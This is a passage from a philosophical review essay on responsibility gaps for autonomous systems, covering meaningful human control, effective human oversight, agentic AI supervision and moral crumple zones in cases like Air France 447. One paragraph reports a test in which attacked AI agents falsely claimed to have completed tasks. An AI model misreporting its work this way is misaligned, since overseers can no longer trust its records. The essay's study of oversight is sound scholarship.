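Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by this test. Sparrow and Heather Roff start from capacities and believe in the gap. Himmelreich starts from capacities and rejects it, as do Steven Kraaijeveld and, on Oimann and Tollon's reading, Danaher in his 2016 paper. Tigard and Coeckelbergh start from practices and also reject it. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in the gap, presumably because anyone who thinks practices create responsibility can suggest changing the practices.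 One problem for Tigard's side is that people in experiments are often willing to blame robots. If practices settle who is responsible, it is hard to say that these people are mistaken.

Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. That seems too strong. They classify Sparrow and Himmelreich as sharing a theory of responsibility, yet the two disagree about how much control a commander has. That control depends partly on the weapon, including how often it picks the wrong target and whether the commander can limit where it goes. Oimann and Tollon come close to admitting this when they complain that philosophers discuss autonomous weapons and cars without saying what any particular system can do.

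### Whether a gap does any harm

In 2022, Königs challenged the pessimists to explain why a machine's autonomy creates gaps in responsibility and why such gaps are bad. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes his position at length to attack it. Königs allows that gaps may arise, but only where the harm does not come from carelessness or malice. If a manufacturer, programmer or operator was negligent, they are to blame, however unpredictable the machine was. Everyone therefore still has a reason to be careful, which is his answer to the worry that people will stop taking care once nobody is responsible for what machines do.

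Champagne replies that nobody can consistently accept that responsibility gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. He thinks "responsibility gap" works like "calamity", which by definition bothers someone, and unlike "hurricane", since a hurricane far out at sea may bother no one. Königs anticipated this reply and says that if being a problem is part of the definition, then there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but it changes very little, because how we define the term doesn't determine whether anyone is worse off.

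Champagne's argument about deterrence has more substance. If people suffer less for causing harm, they will cause more of it. Blame can't deter a machine that feels nothing, and he thinks it would be unfair to blame the makers of a truly autonomous machine, because they have no say in what it does. If such a robot spontaneously murdered people, he writes, it would make no difference whether the Taliban or Disney had built it. He compares these machines to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which fires little cowboys who can change direction in flight, and questions whether we would be right to blame a police officer for where such a bullet went.

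Maybe not, but we would certainly blame whoever issued the gun. Champagne partly accepts this, since he wants society to pressure companies before they release autonomous machines, or to make them accept the consequences in advance. He also admits that these machines have tendencies, which their makers can measure and can therefore be careless about.

He makes a stronger point when he asks how anyone would prove carelessness. Usually we call a manufacturer negligent because its product malfunctioned. If a learning machine can do harm while working as designed, the harm alone doesn't show that anyone was negligent. Outsiders then need test results and internal messages, which the company holds. Königs may be right that careless people remain blameworthy, but this gives them little reason to take care if they don't expect to be found out. Making companies keep and disclose their records would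 help more than settling whether the gap exists.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives other reasons to think that a gap could be harmless. People use punishment to prevent further wrongs and to affirm the dignity of victims, but they can do both without punishing anyone. If a program ignores every cover letter from a woman, a programmer may be able to fix it, and that may be enough to prevent further wrongs. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, a funeral can affirm the soldier's worth even though nobody is to blame.

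But the programmer will fix the hiring program only if somebody notices the fault and reports it to someone with a duty to act. The family also won't learn from a funeral why the army used that weapon. They can reasonably want an officer to explain it, even if they agree that no officer deserves punishment. So a gap in culpability may well be harmless if somebody still takes complaints, explains decisions and makes repairs. The chapter allows for this, because it holds that the people who develop and use AI keep the duties that come with their roles.

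### Tragic choices

Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps would make life better. His argument concerns "tragic choices", in which a person has two or more moral obligations, can't meet them all, and can't say that one cancels the others. He gives the example of a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old.

Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. They argue that because the doctor can't save both patients, she has no duty to save both. Others would work out which choice saves more years of healthy life and call that the right answer. Danaher replies with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If I believe I married on a Friday and then discover it was a Saturday, my old belief disappears. But if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and choose Aruba, I may go on wishing I had seen New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts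 are like conflicts of desire, and that the obligation we fail to meet stays with us. Danaher adds that there are many kinds of value, with no common scale to measure them, and that one person can't replace another. He says readers who doubt this can still accept his argument, because being unsure which value matters more is enough to leave a person with regrets.

Suppose a surgeon has one donated liver and two patients who need it. The younger patient would probably live for decades with it, while the older one has waited much longer and will die within days without it. Danaher describes three ways of coping with a choice like this.

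The surgeon might deny that the choice is tragic, a response Danaher calls *illusionism*. The surgeon could decide that the younger patient had the better claim, so the older one lost nothing they were owed. This belief makes it easier to sleep and to get on with the next operation, and Danaher takes that benefit seriously, since a surgeon paralysed by regret helps nobody. But the belief is false, and the surgeon may not be able to keep believing it after talking to the older patient's family.

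Another way is *delegation*. The surgeon could hand the choice to an ethics committee, whose members may have more expertise and distance. But this only moves the burden to other people. Danaher compares this to content moderation at Facebook, where moderators look at disturbing posts all day so that others don't have to. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make hard moral decisions.

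In the third way, *responsibilisation*, the surgeon makes the choice, admits that it wronged someone and lives with that. Many people would admire this most, and it exercises the surgeon's moral judgement. But the surgeon may suffer guilt out of proportion to what they did, and the family or the press may punish them for a decision that had no right answer.

Danaher proposes delegating the choice to a machine. A program could weigh urgency, benefit and waiting time and name a patient, which would spare the committee members the burden of choosing. But the burden returns if the family can trace the result back to the surgeon and blame the surgeon for it. The surgeon is free of it only if everyone accepts that the choice was not the surgeon's to make and that nobody deserves blame for the outcome. This is a responsibility gap, and Danaher thinks we should sometimes accept it deliberately. He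 limits the proposal to tragic choices and to machines we have good reason to think reliable, and he warns that too much delegation could still weaken our moral judgement.

A lottery would also spare the surgeon. Danaher accepts lotteries where the claims are equal, as when three sailors on a sinking raft draw lots. But we often want something to weigh the claims, and a health service dividing its budget among hospitals may have too much for any person to weigh.

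The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci makes a harder objection. He asks why hospital managers should be less responsible for an allocation they left to a machine than for one they made themselves. Danaher answers that people can be right to delegate a decision without being responsible for the outcome. Two farmers who disagree about a field can take the dispute to an arbitrator, and neither of them is responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. He also thinks that nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a truly tragic choice. The comparison with the arbitrator isn't quite fair, however, because an arbitrator can explain the decision to both farmers, while the older patient's family in Danaher's version has no one to question.

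Someone also has to decide how much a year of waiting counts against a year of expected life in the program. That person then faces the tragic choice, which may be harder to ignore once it is written down as a number. Danaher discusses this objection in connection with COMPAS, a program that some US states used to predict which defendants would reoffend. The debate about COMPAS showed that no system can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once, and that using an algorithm forces people to say which standards they are giving up. Danaher replies that designers can choose a machine-learning system that combines the considerations without revealing how it weighs them, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage.

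This is the weakest part of his argument. He says we should delegate only when we are confident that the machine is reliable and deals with the real trade-offs, but it is hard to be confident if nobody can see how it weighs them. Suppose the older patient lost the liver because a blood test was missing from the file. To the family, this error would look just like a tragic choice, and if they have accepted that there is nobody to ask, they may never discover it.

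It may be possible to lighten the surgeon's burden without hiding anything. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) adopts Danaher's idea of responsibilisation but proposes that people share it. For livers, this might mean that a committee sets the weights in public and one of its members explains them to families. Families would have someone to question, and no one would have to carry the decision alone.

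Powerful institutions might also use Danaher's argument for their own benefit. Rubel, Castro and Pham describe "agency laundering", which means obscuring one's part in an outcome by handing the decision to something else. In their example, Facebook's algorithms helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. Facebook then pointed to the algorithms' complexity, though it controlled them and made money from the sales. Danaher replies that, before delegating a choice, institutions should openly discuss whether it really is tragic, and that social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm.

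He doesn't say who should decide whether a choice is tragic, but it probably shouldn't be the deployer. A health insurer could claim that each nursing home day it covers takes money from another patient. But a Medicare Advantage insurer gains when it pays for less care, while the surgeon gains nothing from choosing which patient gets the liver. Armies face a similar temptation. Filler (2026) warns in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders under pressure to act faster than their enemies may use machines as a pretext for giving up their own judgement.

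### Doing without blame

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, asks whether the practices that a gap would threaten are worth protecting. Gogoshin argues that blame often fails to encourage good behaviour or to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they did, which are the reasons people value it. Blame can make it harder for people with addictions to change. It can also teach people to avoid blame rather than harm, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only because of the fine. And the poorest wrongdoers are often the least able to make amends, so they attract more blame for failing to do so.

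To show that there is an alternative, Gogoshin borrows two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In its early years, Toyota punished and fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers hid small faults, and the company became known for poor workmanship. Later it treated faults as problems with the system and valued the workers who reported them. Its cars then became known for their quality. In air traffic control, errors fell sharply after managers made a similar change.

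These examples are good evidence that blame can make people hide what others need to know. They are weaker evidence that we can do without responsibility, because both systems rely on workers who notice a problem, report it and explain what they did. Toyota began listening to its workers at the same time as it stopped blaming them, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. It also had a strong reason to look for faults, since customers don't want bad cars. An insurer that saves money when a program cuts a stay short has less reason to look for them.

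Gogoshin proposes that before an AI system is deployed, everyone with a legitimate stake in it should know what it does and how often it goes wrong, and should agree to its use. Their agreement should depend on whether the system is necessary and serves the public. If something goes wrong later, they should treat it as a reason to improve the system, not to blame someone. Gogoshin does not settle who counts as a legitimate stakeholder, but nursing-home patients surely would, and it would have been good for them to have a say before NaviHealth used its program on them. It is less clear what patients could do if a company agreed to use a program only as a guide and then turned its predictions into targets.

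## The case that responsibility can be designed in through human control

An agreement about how to use a program means little if nobody can hold the program, or the company that runs it, to its terms. Writers in the third camp think engineers and institutions can secure this accountability in advance. They want to design machines, jobs and rules so that someone always has enough control over a decision to answer for it.

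The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a definition meant to exclude cases where a human in the loop controls very little, such as a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

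### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an everyday action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble on the street and be unable to go out and help, however good the reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the people and the machine together.

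The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must be one that would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. One program seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it was only detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that has never hit a child only because no child has come near its targets isn't tracking the reason to spare children.

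The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for it. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

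The tracing condition requires a single person to understand both what a system can and can't do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for using it but have had too little training and overrate it. The condition fails in this case, even though everyone means well.

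Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the commander has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable.

### A car with a supervising driver

We can check tracking in a car that steers and brakes itself through a city while a driver watches and can take over. We first list the people whose reasons matter. The driver wants to get home safely, pedestrians want to cross the road, and the authorities have set traffic rules. Then we ask whether the car would behave differently if any of these reasons, or the facts on the road, changed. For example, it should brake if a child steps out. It should also respond to the driver's longer plans, because a car can react perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather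 than quickly.

To check tracing, we ask whether each person who designed, sold, approved or uses the car understands its limits and knows that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

Tracking can hold while tracing fails. Suppose the car copes well with everything on its usual route and goes slowly when the driver wants it to. The driver believes it can handle anything and thinks of herself as a passenger. The engineers know that low sun can blind its cameras, but assume the driver is watching for that. The car does what people want day after day, but nobody both knows its weakness and accepts the job of guarding against it.

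Tracing can also hold while tracking fails. Suppose a manager knows the car doesn't slow down for people crossing outside a marked crossing. She also knows the public would hold her responsible for a death, and she releases the car anyway. Responsibility traces easily to her. But the car would drive on whether or not someone was in the road, so it doesn't track the pedestrians' reasons or the traffic rules.

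In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the car's behaviour also depended on the plans of Uber, which had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads, and of Arizona, which had allowed the tests because it wanted to attract technology companies. They think the company and the state therefore share some of the culpability, at least at first sight, and that both owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

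Researchers have begun to apply the two conditions to ordinary drivers. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* turns them into criteria and uses these to analyse interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, claims that a supervising driver will keep feeling responsible only if the situation keeps looking dangerous. If this is right, designers have a problem, because improving how a car drives will make the road look safer and could therefore weaken the driver's sense of responsibility.

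### Why better software or better law is not enough

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the idea of meaningful human control to argue against several other views. They call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists for treating the responsibility gap as new and impossible to close. Like Himmelreich, they would hold a commander responsible for knowingly sending an unpredictable weapon into battle, if the commander was properly trained.

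Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "deflationists" for Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who made the comparison with collapsing bridges. Simpson and Müller hold that engineers have taken enough care once they have made the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not yet for AI. They also worry that Simpson and Müller's standard would let engineers decide how much care is enough. Courts used to let the medical profession define negligence by doctors, but have been moving away from this because professional opinion can put the profession's interests ahead of the public's.

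A more technical proposal is to build AI whose decisions can be explained. But an explanation may come long after the harm and make sense only to specialists. Sometimes blame can be assigned without one. A manager who puts a self-driving car on the road knowing that no one can predict its behaviour is to blame even if no one can explain what it did. Lawyers have proposed compensating victims without requiring proof of fault, or making the machine a legal person that can owe damages. These schemes may compensate victims, but they don't address careless work that happens to hurt nobody, and a rich company can treat the payments as a cost of business.

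Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want institutions to train people for their roles and to build a culture of responsibility, as aviation built a culture of safety. Designers can also change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that cars that can't deal safely with cyclists could have their own lane.

### Could a real system fail?

The complaint against Simpson and Müller, that they assume the standard they need, also applies to meaningful human control. The definition uses the terms "relevant" reasons and "sufficient" response, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can accept it and still disagree about whether a particular system passes. The manager in the example above could say that the car tracks her reasons very well, since she wanted an early release. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would rule this out by requiring cars to obey the traffic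 rules that public authorities set. So someone must decide whose reasons count before anyone can use the tracking condition to fail a car.

Medicare has made that decision for nursing-home patients by entitling each of them to an individual assessment. NaviHealth's program and staff together did not track Frances Walter's need for care, since her coverage ended when the program had predicted it would, despite what her medical notes recorded. The tracing condition was met, because the medical director was in a position to understand both the prediction and the duty to look beyond it. A real system can therefore fail these conditions, and here they also help show what to fix. Holding one more person responsible would not have made the decision respond to her need for care.

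A subtler problem is which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that they must be good reasons, not just whatever motivates someone. But everyone has a good reason not to run over a pedestrian, so a car's response to that reason doesn't show who controls it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* answers that reasons belong to people through their roles. A supervisor has reasons to look after her own students that a stranger doesn't. This works when roles are clear, but they often aren't when several companies supply parts of one system.

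Tracing also doesn't pick out a single person. The condition requires at least one person to qualify, but it doesn't determine who must answer when several do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose plane has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before flying, the pilot should check that the system will leave them able to do their duty, and its designers should make that check possible. But the pilot also has to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and responsibility may trace back to any of them.

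*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* welcomes this "abundance" of responsibility. It argues that each party can owe a full explanation, and that we only need to decide what order to ask them in. That seems too optimistic, because a family that asks a carmaker, a software supplier and a state agency may find that each refers them to the other two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a more practical check. Before anything goes wrong, the organisation asks staff separately when they think a human has to approve an action. If their answers differ, they don't agree on who is responsible for what. If the person who is supposed to answer for an action lacks the authority, information, tools or time to stop it, the organisation should move the responsibility to someone who has them.

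### The person who is supposed to step in

A system can pass the tracing test because a manager in another city satisfies it, even if the reviewer at the screen can do almost nothing. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that oversight is effective only if the reviewer meets four conditions.

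The reviewer needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. They need *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to see the risk and how to reduce it. They need *self-control*, which people lose when they are exhausted or when a task, such as watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, is too dull for anyone to stay focused. And they need *fitting intentions*, a desire to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions are enough to make a reviewer morally responsible, but not to make the oversight effective. They give the example of a racist who reviews a university's admissions program and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This reviewer has power, knowledge and self-control, and so is responsible for the result, but makes the risk worse.

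They also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the reviewer a choice. Suppose a factory robot has a stop button that doesn't work. The person beside it has no causal power, because pressing the button changes nothing. If they believe the button works, they also lack knowledge. Being alert and wanting to protect their colleagues won't help. A reviewer is in the same position if the organisation routinely ignores their decisions. NaviHealth's case managers could recommend more care, but a supervisor suggested that the physician who overturned their recommendations wasn't reading the files. If so, recommending more care was close to a pseudo-option.

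Having an unattractive option is different from having no option. A worker who could halt a whole production line has a real choice, even if halting it would be costly. A medical director who would have displeased an employer by approving more days also had a real choice. This distinction is fair to people who had no power, but it gives little guidance on how much pressure from an employer should excuse.

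Sterz and colleagues leave the conditions vague on purpose, because a person working with a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need to be free to ignore the program's advice. That is reasonable, but they don't say how much power or knowledge is enough, so a deployer can always claim that its reviewers have enough. This matters now that the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

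Good intentions are the hardest condition to meet through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, though satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

### Agents that act too fast to approve

Human review is even harder when a machine acts faster than people can follow. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that a few people supervising swarms of drones in disaster searches may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt the drones or question their reports.

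Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, who worked on the four conditions with Sterz, take up this problem with Maximilian Kiener and Johann Laux in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. In their main example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that answers her mail and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every message, the agent would save her little work, but if she only checked overall patterns now and then, she would notice problems too late.

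They propose that she exercise most of her control beforehand, by writing down four kinds of instruction:

- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first when they conflict
- what it may and may not do, such as which documents it may send to whom
- what it should take into account when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to her students
- when it must stop and hand the decision back to her, for example because it is unsure or the stakes are high

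She then lets the agent work, reads the record of what it did, and revises the instructions. Revising is essential because some harms appear only over time. The agent may have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as the slot being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week it may have turned away mostly students. She may never have written down that students come first, and may realise it only when she sees the pattern.

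If something goes wrong, who has to answer depends on where the process failed.

| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions left something out | She never mentioned her students | She does, and may be to blame |
| She didn't check the record | The agent turned students away for months | She does, and may be to blame |
| The software couldn't represent what she meant | It turned a flexible priority into a rigid rule | The company that supplied it |
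| The agent disobeyed | It sent out a draft that she had told it to keep private | The company that supplied it |
| Nothing, but harm still occurred | A draft leaked in a way that no earlier run had suggested | She does, without being to blame |

The last row is the most controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what happened. Kiener replies that taking precautions also counts as responding to those reasons. The head of the group had the chance to take precautions when she set the limits, so she still owes the owner of the draft an explanation. The paper calls this "strict" answerability because it doesn't depend on fault, like strict liability in law.

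So setting limits in advance can preserve responsibility for an act that no one foresaw, but only as answerability. She may be able to explain why she used the agent and what she told it, but not why it did what it did. Strict answerability also covers only harms that her role gave her a duty to guard against. She is answerable for a leak she couldn't have predicted, since protecting drafts is part of her job, but not for the pessimists' best case, a kind of harm that nobody in her position had reason to think about.

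The method also depends on accurate records. The paper cites a test in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses, and some of the agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. Someone who reads such a report will learn the wrong lesson. Baum and his colleagues accept that people shouldn't use an agent for high-risk work if they can't inspect and correct it properly. They also admit that written instructions and regular reviews can give an appearance of control while changing nothing.

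People outside the arrangement may not be able to use these controls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the controls a builder adds don't make anyone accountable unless the people affected can connect those controls to someone with authority, to evidence and to a remedy. For example, a student whose meeting was declined would need to know that an agent had declined it and who had set the agent's limits.

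The account's biggest limitation is that it covers only one person supervising her own agents. It doesn't yet extend to institutions, to several people who share the supervision, or to agents that negotiate with one another, so it largely leaves out insurers, hospitals and armies.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the whole debate has focused on the wrong gap. They define a responsibility gap as a case where an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human. They argue that this is incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So it must be possible to blame someone. On their view, an apparent gap is either an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or a case where someone is indirectly to blame, such as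 an engineer whose negligence led to a crash.

This argument works only against their own definition. One can coherently say that a harm *seems* to call for someone to answer and that nobody meets the conditions. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), also by Veluwenkamp, is less dismissive and proposes splitting the concept into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

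Their positive proposal is more useful. They say the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when an agent's actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it should have. A machine with no moral understanding should at least behave as if it had that control. A drunk driver has a control gap because drinking has made them an unacceptable danger to others, but a careful, sober driver who causes even a terrible accident because the sun was in her eyes does not. The standard may be stricter for machines, since people forgive some weaknesses in humans that they need not forgive in a car.

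Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close these gaps. They can do this through meaningful human control, safety engineering or social control, or by making the machine a moral agent, if that is possible. This duty applies before anyone is hurt. An unsafe car has a control gap from its first day on the road, and a regulator can act without waiting for a death or deciding who would be to blame for one.

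But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question Simpson and Müller left to engineers. Closing a control gap also doesn't give anyone an explanation. The sober driver did nothing wrong, but a cyclist she injured can still reasonably ask her what happened. An insurer could make its predictions as safe and accurate as anyone wanted and still refuse to tell patients why it stopped paying.

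## The case that organisations decide who answers

Writers in the fourth camp think many apparent responsibility gaps begin with organisations' choices, such as an insurer's refusal to tell patients why it stopped paying. In their view, responsibility remains when machines are involved, and organisations distribute it when they sign contracts, set targets and decide who may see what. They often leave it with people who have little power.

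The argument doesn't depend on machine learning. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made an early version of it about ordinary software in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability, a term she used to mean something close to answerability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restated these barriers for machine learning.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum illustrates *many hands* with the Therac-25 radiation machine, which involved so many programmers and executives that it was hard to see what the most important of them had done.

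*Bugs* become a barrier when everyone accepts that software always has errors, because a developer can then treat any particular error as bad luck. The Uber test car in Arizona failed to recognise the pedestrian it killed as a person, which Uber could call a bug. But Uber had also decided to turn off the manufacturer's own safety features whenever Uber's software was driving, and those features would probably have stopped the car in time.

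People can also *blame the computer*. When the Therac-25 overdoses became public, the New York Times attributed them to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. This was fair to the technicians who ran the machine, since they had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned. But it left out the people who wrote the program and the company that sold it.

The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies commonly use the same licence to forbid copying a program they claim as their property and to disclaim responsibility for any harm it does.

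None of these barriers is inherent to computers. A company can record who wrote and tested each part of a program, and a legislature can make disclaimers unenforceable. The barriers persist partly because they benefit people who would otherwise be held responsible.

### The crash of Air France 447

Nissenbaum's barriers help explain why blame fails to reach the people who build and sell a system. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines who is blamed instead. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's two main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

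Control had begun to move from pilots to computers long before that flight. In older airliners, a pilot's movements worked the plane's controls mechanically. In an Airbus, the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the controls. In its usual mode, the computer overrides a pilot who is about to stall the plane. A plane stalls when it flies too slowly, with its nose too high, for the wings to hold it up. In 1986 an aviation expert promised that the first Airbus of this kind would protect passengers "from any dumb moves by the pilot". Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their careers in such planes, where they mainly watched the instruments.

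Less than two hours out of Rio, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs airspeed readings to fly, so it disconnected. The computer switched to a mode that doesn't prevent stalls, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the stick back to climb, and a stall warning sounded. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but he kept pulling back. His colleague tried to take over. The Airbus lets only one pilot control it at a time, and neither stick moves to show what the other pilot is doing, so one man was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

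The nose rose so high that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators concluded that the frozen tubes had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had made it fatal. They also mentioned the pilots' training and the way the plane presented information to them. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A typical CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

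Elish argues that aviation rules encourage this way of seeing an accident. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. By that standard, an autopilot has worked properly even when it hands a confused crew a plane they can barely control, so only the crew can have failed.

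The case doesn't fit Elish's definition perfectly. The pilots had more control in those last minutes than in normal flight, and she accepts that they had enough time and information to recover. But they lacked practice, and the cockpit didn't make the situation clear. So it is probably more accurate to say that they made a serious mistake which other people had made likely.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, her other main case, is a clearer example. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No gauge showed them the level of cooling water directly, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full throughout. A presidential commission criticised the whole system but wrote that, without "human failures", the accident would have been a minor one.

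Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, and they can't show how common it is. She uses the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the first public reports, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. Days after the Uber crash, for example, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators published their findings about the software two months later.

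Courts can also move blame back to organisations. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found mistakes but no proof that those mistakes had caused the crash. The presiding judge on appeal, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, a point close to Elish's.

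The correction took 17 years, and each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* puts at a few minutes of revenue. The verdict may not be final, since Airbus (2026) has announced an appeal to France's highest court. "Solely" also seems to go too far in the other direction, because the companies failed, but a pilot also kept pulling back on the stick.

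### How a reviewer can protect a bad tool

Many governments have tried to make algorithms safer by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021) examined 41 of these policies and argues that they can do the opposite. He first claims that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. One reason is workload. In comments published in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he said that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

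If he is right about that, the policies not only fail but also make flawed programs easier to adopt. An agency that wants to use an inaccurate or biased program can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, even though requiring this has not improved the program. When the program later does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can say that the reviewer should have caught the error.

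In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending whose maker kept its formula secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores, as long as they received written warnings about the program's limits and didn't let a score decide the sentence. The judge's freedom to disregard a score helped make the secret formula acceptable, but nobody had to show that judges can tell which scores to disregard. In Detroit, officers arrested the wrong man because of a false match by facial recognition software, and the police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives may well have been careless, but the department had also chosen to give them software that produces false matches.

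Private companies have similar arrangements. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve changes that junior and mid-level colleagues make with the help of AI. This could be a good safeguard if the senior engineers have time to review each change, because they will catch mistakes that beginners miss. But if one engineer has to approve fifty changes in a morning, there is little time to check each one, and the requirement mainly determines who is blamed when something goes wrong.

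Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. For example, a welfare office that wanted to use a program to flag possible fraud could give caseworkers old files, some with flags it knew to be wrong, and count how many of the wrong flags they rejected. If they accepted most of them, the office could not count their review as a safeguard.

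This puts the burden on the leaders who choose the program, before anyone has been hurt. But if, as Green argues, a human reviewer can make a bad program look acceptable, a public vote could do so even more effectively, particularly if the agency ran the tests itself, with caseworkers who had plenty of time and knew they were in a test. Approval would have to lapse if results in daily use were worse than in the tests. Green also designed the procedure for governments, and a private company has no public body that must approve its programs unless a legislature creates one.

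### Naming someone in advance

An organisation might hope to avoid all this by naming an owner for each system who agrees beforehand to answer for whatever it does. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something like this for armies in 2015. A senior commander would write a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for anything an autonomous weapon did, as a condition of holding the post.

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will*, Kiener (2022) replies that this can't work for blame, because blame implies fault. If the commander took every proper precaution, an earlier promise doesn't make them guilty, just as announcing that you deserve hatred doesn't make you deserve it. If the commander was careless, they are to blame whether or not they promised anything. The law sometimes punishes people who were not at fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike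 unlawful killing in war.

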